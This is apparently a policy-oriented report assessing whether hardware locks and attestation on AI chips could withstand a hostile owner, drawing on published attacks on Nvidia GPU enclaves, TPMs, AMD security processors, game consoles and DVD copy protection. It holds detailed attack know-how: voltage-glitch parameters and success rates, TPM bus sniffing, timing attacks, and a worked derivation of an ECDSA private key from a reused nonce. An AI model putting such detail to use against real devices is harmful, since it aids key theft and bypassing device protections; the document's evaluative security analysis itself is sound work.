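Attacks on Nvidia hardware in 2026 have so far not compromised the protected GPU itself. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that flip bits in graphics memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, which can let an attacker take control of the host computer. The attacks targeted RTX cards, whose memory chips sit outside the processor's package. The H100 uses a different type of memory.

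Gu and colleagues also examined the traffic between the CPU and the H100 in confidential mode. The two processors establish 44 keys to protect this traffic, and the GPU hides 99.78 per cent of its control registers from the host. The researchers found that the contents of certain control messages were encrypted, but their queue information, such as message counts and sequence numbers, was not. A host could also learn something from timing. These leaks reveal a little about what the GPU is doing but do not expose the data or the keys.

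No one appears to have published a case of extracting a data-centre GPU's identity key. This is weaker evidence of security than it may seem, because few outsiders have been able to look for a way to do it. Gu and colleagues say the system's proprietary parts still make it difficult to analyse.

### The vendors' reply

Intel, AMD and Nvidia all exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protections they promise for their enclaves, according to Goodin. Intel said it would not assign WireTap or Battering RAM a number in the public catalogue of security flaws, and it did not change its position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about aliasing by someone with access to the motherboard. Nvidia told Goodin that using physical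 controls alongside protections such as TDX reduces the risk to GPUs.

The companies can fairly say that they documented the limit and that most cloud servers stand in guarded buildings where strangers cannot attach equipment to the memory. But the limit has been much less visible in marketing. Goodin found Nvidia saying that its enclaves protect against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and counted more than a dozen organisations making similarly confusing or false claims. TEE.fail disproves the "tamper-proof" claim that RAND's guide repeated, at least for current server enclaves from Intel and AMD.

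The companies also have a financial reason not to fix the problem. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would bring significant trade-offs in the total cost of owning a server. Intel offers an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which it says gives additional protection against aliasing. Intel does not claim the mode stops someone from reading repeated ciphertexts, and TEE.fail affects those same processor families.

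Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no microcode update can change the encryption in processors already sold. Software can hide repeated values by attaching a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data before encryption, but this doubles the memory that the protected data needs. Future hardware might do better. *Secure Scattered Memory* proposes a design based on secret sharing, which splits data into pieces that reveal nothing separately, and reports that protection against replay reduced performance by about 10 per cent compared with AES-XTS. Yet *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel discontinued the consumer version of SGX, which had resisted this kind of attack, partly because of its performance. It argues that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not currently realistic.

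### When the owner is the adversary

Intel advises customers to find out who physically controls a machine before trusting it. When a government checks on chips in a rival's data centre, the rival controls the machines, so Intel's advice implies that the government should not rely on the enclave.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that other users accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings, or require proof of a server's location. Goodin reports that some blockchain services have moved in this direction, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines. These remedies work when the user trusts somebody at the site, but a government looking for smuggled chips has nobody there it can trust.

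Proposals for verifying AI work sometimes adopt the vendors' assumption without testing it against this kind of owner. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of large AI models, treats the server's operator as an adversary who can manipulate everything outside the enclave, but assumes that the TDX processor and the H100 work as described. That assumption is reasonable if the operator attacks only through software, but an operator with an interposer could take an afternoon to forge the TDX quote that the proof depends on.

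How much this matters depends on what a government wants the hardware to do:

- **Prove what a chip computed.** This is the most exposed use, because the CPU's quote is the customer's evidence about the software. An owner who can forge it could declare a small, permitted training run while the GPUs did something else.
- **Protect secrets from the owner.** An interposer can extract keys from a CPU enclave, and model weights held under those keys would then be readable. The GPU's own memory is harder to reach.
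- **Show that a particular GPU exists and is responding.** The H100's identity key is still unbroken in public, and it does not depend on the CPU's keys. A location check that used only the GPU's signature would survive TEE.fail.
- **Enforce a usage licence.** A licence check in the GPU's firmware runs inside the package. None of the memory-bus attacks touched it, so they do not show that it would hold or that it would fail.

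Catching the owner afterwards would also be difficult. Goodin notes that the equipment does not need to be reconnected after the attack, and one version fits in a 17-inch briefcase. An inspector who arrived the following week could find an unmodified server with current firmware and a valid certificate, while its key was in use on another machine. Intel can revoke a leaked key's certificate only after someone discovers the leak.

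## Attacks on TPMs and fault injection against security processors

Security processors hold a device's keys and check its firmware. Attacks on them are better evidence of how secure a licence check inside a chip would be than attacks on memory traffic are. The most familiar security processor is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which almost every modern PC contains.

### How a TPM records a computer's start-up

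A TPM stores keys and keeps a record, in special registers, of the software that a computer loads as it starts. This is called measured boot. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) explains that software can only extend these registers and cannot write a value of its choice into them. To extend a register, the TPM joins its current value to the new one, hashes the pair and stores the result. The register returns to zero only when the TPM resets.

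Suppose a computer starts in three stages (firmware, boot loader and operating system) whose hashes are h₁, h₂ and h₃. Before each stage runs, the code that is already running sends that stage's hash to the TPM. If H is the hash function, the register goes through these values:

R₁ = H(0, h₁)

R₂ = H(R₁, h₂)

R₃ = H(R₂, h₃)

If someone alters the boot loader, the firmware sends a different hash, and both R₂ and R₃ change. The altered boot loader cannot restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input that hashes to it.

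The TPM can use R₃ to seal a key, releasing it only when the register holds an expected value. BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, relies on this by default, so the computer unlocks its disk without asking for a password. The TPM can also sign the register's value for a remote verifier, which can recalculate R₃ from a log of measurements that the computer supplies. *TPMSpy* (2026) notes that most boot components lack a precise description of how they use the TPM, so the log is hard to verify independently.

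All of this depends on accurate measurements. One false measurement is enough to defeat it, because the code it lets in makes all the later ones. If an attacker gets the firmware to run an altered boot loader but send h₂, the hash of the genuine one, R₂ will still be correct. The altered boot loader can then start any operating system and send h₃, so R₃ will be correct too. The TPM will release the disk key and sign a report that wrongly shows the genuine software running.

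*Not Discrete Enough* (2026) demonstrates a shorter attack on TPMs that are separate chips. Attackers with brief physical access and a way to boot their own system can reset the TPM and send it the expected hashes, which are not secret. The same attack worked on an earlier generation of TPMs more than 20 years ago.

### Reading the wires, or opening the chip

A separate TPM sends a released key to the main processor over motherboard wires. Nurmi, writing for the security company WithSecure, notes that this traffic is unencrypted by default. In 2024 a YouTuber read a BitLocker key off those wires in 43 seconds with a device that cost under $10, according to Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker encryption broken in 43 seconds with sub-$10 Raspberry Pi Pico*. The laptop was an easy target. Hackaday's *Beating BitLocker in 43 Seconds* (2024) describes it as a ten-year-old Lenovo with an unused connector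 position on the board, and adds that a thief would still need the drive or time to copy it. But in *Wake up and smell the BitLocker keys* (2024), NVISO used a Dell business laptop running Windows 11 for its own demonstration, and considers that model representative of most corporate laptops with separate TPMs.

In these attacks, the TPM worked as designed and released the key because its registers held the correct values. Microsoft advises adding a PIN so that switching the machine on is not enough to release the key.

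In February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army security specialist, described at a conference how he had attacked the inside of an Infineon chip from a family that included TPMs. A fine wire mesh covered the circuits, and breaking it would have disabled the chip. He mapped the mesh, bridged its connections with a focused ion beam workstation, and made holes three micrometres across. He then placed a needle on the wires that fed the processor core, where instructions have to travel unencrypted.

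GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) reports that Tarnovsky's work on the chip took six months and would have cost about $200,000 commercially. Wilson's *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (2010) gives about nine months. Tarnovsky said that once he had the method, he could get into another chip in six or seven hours and read anything stored on it.

Infineon did not dispute the attack. Its vice president Joerg Borchert told CBS News in *PC Security Chip Hacked* that the risk was manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the TPM standard, said it had never claimed that physical attack was impossible. Borchert's answer is reasonable for a stolen laptop but weaker for a licensing scheme, where the attacker may own thousands of the same chip and want to compromise them all.

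### Keys that leak through timing

An attacker could recover keys from some TPMs without any physical tools. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) timed how long TPMs took to sign messages with ECDSA. TEE.fail attacked the same signing method by recovering k, the secret number used to make each signature. On Intel's firmware TPM and a separate chip from STMicroelectronics, signing was faster when k began with zeros, because the calculation skipped them.

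Timing reveals only part of k, whereas TEE.fail's method reveals all of it. But an attacker who collects many signatures with a short k can use lattice reduction, a standard mathematical technique, to find the one private key that makes every k short. This takes about a minute or less. In Intel's case, k started with at least four zero bits in about one of every 16 signatures. Each of those signatures yields roughly four bits of information about a 256-bit key, so the attacker needs at least 64 of them. The researchers used 78, which required collecting about 1,248 signatures (78 × 16).

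Working from another computer on the local network, they also recovered a server's key by timing about 44,000 connections to it over five hours. Intel issued a firmware update in November 2019. STMicroelectronics gave the researchers a revised chip, which resisted the attack. The original chip had been certified as resistant to this kind of leak.

### Why a brief voltage drop can pass a signature check

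Transistors switch more slowly when their supply voltage falls, but the processor's clock does not slow down with them. If the voltage dips for a moment, some results are not ready in time, and the processor may store a wrong value or skip an instruction. Most such faults crash the machine. But a signature check ends in a decision to continue or stop, and a fault at that moment can make the processor continue even if the signature is invalid.

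*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes a voltage fault injection attack on the security processor built into AMD's server chips. The processor's boot ROM loads AMD's public key from a memory chip on the motherboard and checks the key's hash before trusting it. The researchers substituted their own public key and lowered the voltage during that check. If the boot ROM accepted the key, every later check passed normally, because they had signed the altered firmware themselves.

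Each failed attempt forced a restart that took about three seconds. With the best settings, about one attempt in 510 succeeded on Zen 1, the oldest of the three generations tested, and about one in 780 on Zen 3, the newest. The average wait for a success was 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3, but successes were unevenly spread, so these averages do not give a worst case. Finding the settings for a processor took about 30 minutes of manual work and then up to six hours of automatic searching. The main equipment cost about $42.

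They could then extract the keys that AMD's processors use to sign attestation reports. As proof, they signed their paper's title with the keys and published the signatures, which anyone can check against AMD's public keys. An attacker needs to buy only one processor to forge reports about machines elsewhere. The Zen 3 processor belonged to the Milan generation, on which Shen and Qin later achieved the same result with software alone. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement about the attack.

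Jacob and colleagues used the same fault against AMD's firmware TPM, which runs on the security processor in its laptop and desktop chips. They extracted a secret unique to each chip and used it to decrypt everything the TPM had stored. The parts cost under $200, and attacking a new device took two to three hours. After that, they could repeat the decryption in about 15 minutes by reading the motherboard's memory chip, without another fault. The secret never changes, so an attacker could extract it before the computer reached its user.

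The attack bypassed all of the TPM's rules, including its limit on PIN guesses. Jacob and colleagues estimate that guessing a four-digit PIN takes 3.5 days with the limit and half a second without it.

### Separate or built in

The record does not clearly favour either kind of TPM:

| | Separate TPM chip | Firmware TPM in the main processor |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the connection | 43 seconds on an old laptop | No exposed wires |
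| Timing | STMicroelectronics: key recovered in 80 minutes | Intel: key recovered in under 4 minutes |
| Opening the chip | Infineon: months of work, then 6 to 7 hours per chip | No public case known to Jacob and colleagues in 2023 |
| Voltage faults | No case in these studies | AMD: 2 to 3 hours per device |

Jacob and colleagues preferred separate chips for keys that should never leave the TPM, because they knew of no attack that had exposed a separate chip's whole contents. That reason is hard to reconcile with Tarnovsky's 2010 claim. By contrast, *Not Discrete Enough* argues that a TPM inside the processor has a fundamentally smaller attack surface in practice.

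The H100's security processors are inside the GPU, so they resemble firmware TPMs. The owner cannot read their decisions from a bus but does control their power supply.

### Countermeasures, and what happened to one set of them

The simplest defence is to check twice. If two checks failed independently, each with the Zen 3 odds of one in 780, an attacker would need about 780 × 780 = 608,000 attempts, or roughly three weeks at 1,100 attempts an hour. But a longer disturbance might defeat both checks at once, and an attacker can also inject two faults. Software can also store "yes" and "no" as long patterns that differ in many bits, so that one flipped bit does not turn one into the other. Buhren and Krachenfels consider such measures promising because they work against all kinds of fault, although they slow the software somewhat.

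Adding a random delay before a security check makes a fault injection attack harder to time. The AMD attack relied on the check happening at a predictable point after the processor finished reading the key. The final settings for Zen 3 covered about 50 nanoseconds. If the boot ROM waited for a random time of up to a millisecond, the same pulse would arrive at the right moment only once in 20,000 tries, and the average time to success would grow from under an hour to more than a year. This defense works only if the attacker cannot detect when the delay ends, for example from the chip's power use.

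Glitch detectors monitor a chip's supply voltage and stop the chip when they detect a disturbance. Intel has added detection circuits to the security processor that runs its firmware TPM. Nvidia has a patent on circuits in separate voltage domains that monitor one another, although the patent does not show that the H100 contains them. Buhren and Krachenfels call this approach promising, but they also warn that some voltage drops may cause faults without triggering a particular detector.

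Newer work supports that warning. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) studied the sensors in FPGAs, chips whose logic the buyer can reconfigure. They argue that, because of how power spreads through a system, a fault can be directed at its target without affecting nearby sensors. Temperature also shifts the detection threshold, and ageing can create unnoticed gaps in detection. Making the sensors more sensitive creates another risk. *Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)*, a guide for authors at a chip-design conference, points out that an attacker may set off sensors on purpose to disable a device. If AI chips erased their keys whenever a sensor fired, a saboteur could trigger the sensors to disable a rival's data centre.

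Attackers' tools are improving as well. *GlitchLab* (2026) automates the search for effective fault settings and needs neither source code nor a map of the chip's weak points.

The computer maker Raspberry Pi tested several defences together by inviting the public to break its RP2350 microcontroller in a contest from August 2024 to January 2025. Tom's Hardware's *It looks like the Raspberry Pi RP2350 Hacking Challenge has been beaten* describes the target as having secure boot on, its debugging port disabled and its glitch detector running. Contestants and invited researchers found five attacks, one of which used a fault to start unverified code, according to stacksmashing's *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*. heise online's *Raspberry Pi RP2350* reports that four winners received $20,000 each, and that somebody also attacked the glitch detector. The methods included voltage pulses, lasers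 and electromagnetic fields, and all required physical access.

Raspberry Pi's second contest, launched in July 2025, offered a prize for extracting the key that protects the RP2350's encrypted firmware by measuring the chip's power use. Almost six months later nobody had won, and Raspberry Pi announced in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) that it would remove one of the defences to make the task easier. Careful design can evidently hold off side-channel attacks for a while, even on a small chip that anyone can buy.

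### A licence check on one security processor

If an AI chip's firmware enforced a usage licence, an attacker could target either the licence check or the firmware check at start-up. The licence check would have to be defeated again whenever a licence ran out. Defeating the start-up check once would let the attacker load firmware with no licence check, and the chip would run freely until its next restart. A 46-minute wait at start-up is a small loss for a chip that trains models for weeks at a time. Buhren and Krachenfels note that their controller fits inside an ordinary server case and could work unattended with minor changes.

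One proposed fix for stolen keys is to derive a chip's signing key from a hash of the firmware it has loaded, so that altered firmware gets a different key and cannot sign as the genuine version. The H100 already derives its attestation key this way. This helps a verifier who requests a report from the chip, but it would not stop a smuggler, who can keep the chip offline and still use its computing power.

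The check also can't be repaired on chips already sold if the weakness is in the boot ROM. Petrie's off-switch is meant to avoid the problem by spreading the decision over thousands of blocks.

A chip could instead limit the number of tries by permanently disabling itself after, for example, ten failed firmware checks. The count would have to cover the chip's whole life, or an attacker could reset it with a normal start. At the Zen 3 odds, ten tries would succeed on about 1.3 per cent of chips, or roughly 31 of the 2,400 in CNAS's smuggling case. But the counter is another check that a fault might skip, and a corrupted firmware file could cause a data centre's working chips to disable themselves. The AMD results do not show how an H100 would respond to the same attack, since its power supply, detectors and boot code are different.

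## Game consoles, copy protection and Nvidia's mining limiter

A game console runs only software that its maker has signed. Makers earn a fee on each game and want to keep out pirated copies. Some owners want to run pirated games, their own programs or Linux, and can work on the machine at home for as long as they like. The owner of an AI chip with a usage licence would be in much the same position, so consoles are the closest civilian test of whether a maker can keep a restriction in place on a device it has sold.

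### Xbox 360: the reset glitch

Microsoft released the Xbox 360 in 2005. According to the hacking blog icode4.coffee, the console used a custom processor with on-chip security features and encrypted all code, both in storage and while running. A hypervisor, a small program beneath the operating system, controlled what could execute. Nearly 20 years after the launch, no software-only attack was known, according to the blog, but a later post, *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, describes one.

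Owners broke into the Xbox 360 through its hardware long before that. In 2011 a hacker known as GliGli found a form of fault injection that used the processor's reset line. PT SWARM's *Xbox 360 security in details* explains that a normal signal on this line restarts the processor, but a very short one can make it execute some instructions wrongly. At start-up, the boot code hashed each new stage and compared the result with a stored hash. Free60's *Reset Glitch Hack*, the discoverers' account, says a well-timed pulse made the comparison return "no differences" even when the hashes differed. The console then ran an altered boot loader, which could load almost anything.

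Microsoft could not change how the processors it had sold reacted to a pulse, but it could rewrite the boot code. ConsoleMods' *Xbox 360:RGH* lists the first version of the attack as working only up to a particular release of the system software. Hackers responded with new versions, and Hackaday's *A Robust Guide To The Xbox 360 Glitch Hack* (2024) describes the attack on several models and hardware revisions. The attack was a hardware modification that somebody had to solder into each console.

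### PlayStation 3: one secret number used twice

Sony's PlayStation 3 of 2006 had signed and encrypted software, a hypervisor, and an isolated processor core for its most sensitive code. Hackers took four years to break these protections. In *Console Hacking 2010*, presented at a hacker conference in December 2010, bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) compared this with 11 days for the iPhone, one month for the Nintendo Wii and twelve months for the Xbox 360.

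The speakers, from a group called fail0verflow, thought the PS3 had gone unbroken for so long because few people had a reason to attack it. People who wanted to run Linux or their own programs had broken most of the devices on the group's list, and piracy followed. Sony had let owners install Linux on the PS3, but it left that option out of the slim model in 2009 and later removed it from older consoles. The group counted 12 months from the closure to the break. This is one case, explained by the people who broke the console, but it suggests that long survival does not prove the hardware is strong.

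The group's attack began with a mistake in the code that loads Sony's list of banned software. The code did not check a length written in the list, so an oversized list overwrote other memory and let the group extract decryption keys. With these keys, they could read the ECDSA signatures on Sony's software, and they found that Sony had used the same secret number in different signatures.

The TEE.fail researchers had to watch memory traffic to learn k, the secret number behind an ECDSA signature, but if two signatures share one k, anyone can calculate it. Let h₁ and h₂ be the hashes of two signed messages and s₁ and s₂ the second halves of their signatures. The first half, r, depends only on k and is therefore the same in both. Writing out s = (h + r × d) / k for each message gives two equations with two unknowns, k and the private key d. Subtracting one from the other removes d, which leaves

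k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

d = (s₁ × k − h₁) / r

For example, if h₁ = 4, h₂ = 14, r = 3, s₁ = 5 and s₂ = 7, then k = −10 / −2 = 5, and d = (5 × 5 − 4) / 3 = 7. Real signatures use very large numbers and modular arithmetic, but the steps are the same. Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* (2020) points out that an attacker can also spot the mistake easily, because the repeated r is visible in the signatures.

The private key had never been inside a console, so no tamper resistance in the PS3 could have protected it. Four days after the talk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011), the iPhone hacker GeoHot published the console's root key, which anyone could use to sign code so that it appeared to come from Sony. Fail0verflow's chart of the start-up chain marks two of the earliest loaders as impossible to update, so Sony could do little to fix consoles it had already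 sold.

An issuer of chip licences could make the same mistake. Petrie's off-switch might need 23,000 signatures a second, and with ECDSA, repeating k even once would reveal the private key used to license every chip. Signing software can avoid this by calculating k from the private key and the message, but someone has to check that it does.

Earlier in 2010, Sony had fixed a firmware flaw that hackers exploited through the USB port. They got around the fix by extracting the keys that authenticate a service mode and using a leaked Sony service program to reinstall the vulnerable version.

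### Nintendo Switch: a flaw in Nvidia's boot ROM

Nvidia designed the Tegra X1 processor in the Nintendo Switch, which went on sale in March 2017. In April 2018, Katherine Temkin of the hacking collective ReSwitched published a flaw in the chip's boot ROM. MITRE's *TID-220* describes a buffer overflow in the boot ROM's USB recovery mode, which accepted more data than it had room for. Temkin wrote in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that an attacker could run their own code before any of the chip's lock-outs took effect and read out secrets burned into its fuses.

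Fail0verflow had found the same flaw independently. According to the group's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, somebody published the flaw two days before fail0verflow's own 90-day disclosure period ended on 25 April. The group must therefore have known about it by late January, within eleven months of the Switch's launch.

iPhone in Canada's *Security Researchers Find ‘Unpatchable’ Vulnerability in Nintendo Switch Consoles* put the number of vulnerable consoles at 14.8 million. The Tegra X1 was also in Nvidia's own Shield and Google's Pixel C tablet, as Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date* noted. The factory could make small corrections to the boot ROM in new chips, but nobody could correct a chip that had left. Kotaku Australia relays Temkin's defence of this arrangement: if owners' consoles could accept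 boot ROM patches, an attacker with a strong enough exploit could write patches too.

The Tegra attack exploited an ordinary programming error in a small piece of Nvidia code and, unlike the Xbox 360 attack, did not require making the hardware misbehave. The error was a class break across several companies' products. The H100 has different boot code, and its designers may well have learned from the Tegra, but outsiders cannot confirm that without access to the code.

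### Xbox One: twelve years

The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its hardware defences until 2026. Tony Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, explained the design in a 2019 talk, according to Pure Xbox (2026). A dedicated security processor starts first and checks the software before it releases the rest of the system. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes a boot ROM with only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, which Microsoft reviewed heavily. Software needed two kinds of valid signature. A memory protection unit restricted what the boot code could touch, and random delays made it harder for attackers to time faults. Microsoft had also disabled the debugging connections that would have shown an outsider what the processor was doing.

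In March 2026 Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack named Bliss at the RE//verse conference. He needed two voltage faults in the same start-up. One made the boot ROM skip the step that turned on memory protection, and the other made it jump into data he had supplied. Each fault worked about one time in a hundred, so both worked about once in 10,000 attempts. If each restart took three seconds, as in the AMD experiments, the average wait would be a little over eight hours. Finding the right settings took millions of restarts, and each million would take about five weeks at that speed. The random delays did not stop him because he could follow the processor's progress through its power use and other signals.

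Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) includes a description of the break as unpatchable and complete, allowing the console's games and firmware to be decrypted. TechSpot calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. The coverage draws on Gaasedelen's own presentation, so the success rates are one researcher's figures. The attack applies to early Xbox One hardware, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as too complex for widespread use.

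Fail0verflow's point about motive also applies to the Xbox One. From 2016 Microsoft let owners switch an ordinary console into a developer mode that ran their own programs, which removed one of the usual reasons to attack it. But the defences mattered too, since a capable attacker needed two unlikely faults, while one had been enough for AMD's server chips.

| Console | What failed | Time from launch | Could the maker repair consoles already sold? |
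|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 (2005) | A reset pulse made a hash comparison pass | About 6 years; other methods took 12 months | Partly; updates blocked some versions of the attack |
| PlayStation 3 (2006) | Sony reused a secret number when signing | 4 years | Partly; the earliest loaders could not change |
| Nintendo Switch (2017) | Programming error in the boot ROM | 13 months | No |
| Xbox One (2013) | Two voltage faults in the boot ROM | Over 12 years | No |

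### Keys that every player had to share

Film studios had a harder problem than console makers, because a disc had to play on every licensed machine. DVDs used the Content Scramble System (CSS). Each disc carried its own key encrypted about 400 times, once under each of the keys that manufacturers could build into their players. In 1999, about three years after the first DVD players went on sale, hackers extracted a poorly protected player key from Xing's software player and released a decryption program, DeCSS. The cipher was so weak that other people soon worked out many of the remaining player keys.

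AACS, the copy-protection system for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, used a strong cipher and arranged its keys much more carefully. But software players still had to hold usable keys in the memory of an ordinary PC. In February 2007, less than a year after the first HD DVD players went on sale, a hacker called arnezami watched a player's memory and found a key that worked on all the discs released up to then. The system's managers could at least retire a leaked key on later discs.

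HDCP, which Intel developed, encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. Each device has its own set of 40 secret numbers instead of a shared key, but one master key generates all the sets by simple linear arithmetic. In 2001, cryptographers showed that anyone who collected the secret numbers of about 40 devices could calculate the master key. The master key appeared on the internet in September 2010, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone who had it could make valid sets for any number of new devices. Clipper's seeds created the same danger for each batch of chips.

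In the CSS and AACS cases, attackers targeted the worst-protected licensed product instead of the sealed players in people's homes. The H100's attestation keys differ from chip to chip, but any scheme that put the same symmetric key into several manufacturers' chips would have the same weakness, because all the chips would be only as secure as those of the most careless manufacturer.

### Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter

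In 2021 Nvidia tried to restrict what people could do with GPUs they had bought. The cryptocurrency Ethereum paid "miners" for doing a particular hashing calculation. GPUs did this well, and miners were buying cards that gamers wanted. In February, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that drivers for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate (hashes computed per second) by about half. Nvidia launched separate mining cards at the same time, so it had a commercial reason for the limit too.

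Nvidia said that its software "cannot be hacked to remove the limiter", then changed its statement to say that end users could not remove it, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. It described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS (the firmware stored on the card). The driver detected mining, and signature checks on the driver and the BIOS were meant to stop owners from substituting altered versions. Other checks tested for signs of a mining rig, such as a card with no monitor or with an unusually narrow connection to the motherboard.

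Nvidia accidentally undid part of the limiter less than a month after introducing it. In March the company gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked the complete throttling code. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that Nvidia could not take the driver back because its genuine signature meant cards accepted it, it had no expiry date, and copies were already circulating. Some of the other checks still worked, and there was no Linux version, which large mining operations would have preferred.

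Nvidia's remedy was rollback protection. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would refuse any driver older than 466.27, which was newer than the faulty driver despite its lower number. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had blown a fuse in the new chips so that they required a newer BIOS, which required a newer driver. Cards that miners already owned could still use the old driver. In late May Nvidia also began shipping limited versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, labeled "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling again said, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, that cards already sold would not change.

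By August 2021 the mining company NiceHash had software that reached 70 per cent of full mining speed on cards with the limiter, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Another program used the remaining 30 per cent to mine a second currency. In May 2022 NiceHash reached 100 per cent on nearly all of the cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti went from 77 million to about 108 million hashes a second. Two cards released that year had a revised limiter, and within weeks NiceHash reached 90 per cent on those, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

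In early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and claimed to have taken more than a terabyte of data, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*. Digital Trends reported that the group offered to sell a tool that removed the limiter for $1 million, but could not confirm that the tool was real. A state that wanted Nvidia's firmware source code could also try to hack the company, and would have no reason to publicize it.

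Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia's drivers reportedly dropped the limit soon afterwards. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* said the limiter had become mostly, if not entirely, circumventable. That was accurate by the end, but it understates how well the limiter worked in its first year. Cards with the second version went on sale in late May 2021 and were not fully unlocked for about eleven of the sixteen months in which Ethereum mining was still possible, although miners had recovered about two-fifths of the lost speed after three months. Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, thought the limiter had somewhat reduced the cards' appeal to miners.

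Miners did not have to forge an Nvidia signature to get around the limiter. HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* notes that changing or disguising a mining program could fool the detector. Any rule about which work is permitted has this weakness, because the chip must recognise forbidden work in software that the owner writes. Ethereum mining was easy to detect because it used a single published algorithm that ran unchanged for months. A chip enforcing a rule against large AI training runs would have to distinguish them from scientific simulations and other AI work that use much of the same arithmetic. A usage licence that counts every operation avoids this problem, but it also restricts lawful work.

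Nvidia has used similar locks on cards for export. A user on a Chinese forum reported that the RTX 5090D, a card for the Chinese market, throttled certain AI and mining workloads after three seconds. That report was the only evidence for the throttling in Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*. Jon Peddie Research says that Nvidia locked the AI throughput of a later version, the RTX 5090 D v2, in firmware. China then banned the card.

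### How far hobbyists resemble a chip importer

Console hackers had little money, but there were many of them, and they published what they found, though few console owners used it. Fail0verflow counted about a million users of its Homebrew Channel for 73 million Wii consoles, or 1.4 per cent. A company with 2,400 smuggled GPUs would apply a working method to all of them. It could also pay engineers to do the soldering that put off most console owners, and it would keep the method secret, so Nvidia might never learn which flaw to fix in the next chip.

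An importer also has more to lose than a hobbyist, who can try again if a modified console fails to start. A data centre that buys openly depends on Nvidia for drivers, repairs and future orders, and would struggle to hide thousands of modified boards from staff and inspectors. Each modification could also introduce a fault, and one failed chip can interrupt a cluster's training run. These risks would deter a cloud company in Malaysia much more than a buyer of smuggled chips, who has already given up Nvidia's support.

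The makers' incentives also differ. Microsoft and Sony lost income when people pirated games, so they paid for strong protection and kept improving it. Nvidia would build a licence lock because a government required it, and a better lock would win it no customers. The Xbox One shows what a motivated company could achieve with a small, heavily reviewed boot ROM. A mandate that requires only that a mechanism exist would give Nvidia little reason to make the same effort.

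## Smartphone secure enclaves against police extraction tools

The security hardware in a smartphone protects its owner against anyone else who gets hold of the phone, often the police, whereas the hardware in a games console restricts its owner. Most of the public record of police attempts to break into phones concerns two companies, the Israeli firm Cellebrite and Magnet Forensics, which sells the Graykey device. Cellebrite (2026) claims more than 7,000 customers, including police forces, defence and intelligence organisations and businesses. Phones therefore show how well mass-produced secure hardware resists attackers with government funding.

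### How the phone makes its key

An iPhone encrypts its storage and computes the key to the user's data instead of storing it. The computation uses the passcode and a random number called the UID, which is fixed in the chip's fuses at manufacture. It takes place in the Secure Enclave, an isolated processor inside the iPhone's main chip. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, even the enclave's own software cannot read the UID and can only use it through a hardware circuit that encrypts and decrypts data.

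Someone who copies the encrypted storage to a faster computer does not have the UID, so every guess at the passcode has to happen on the phone. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* explains that the company makes each guess take about 80 milliseconds. Trying every possible code would take:

- four digits: 10⁴ × 0.08 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- six digits: 10⁶ × 0.08 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours
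- six lower-case letters and digits: 36⁶ × 0.08 ≈ 174 million seconds, or about 5.5 years

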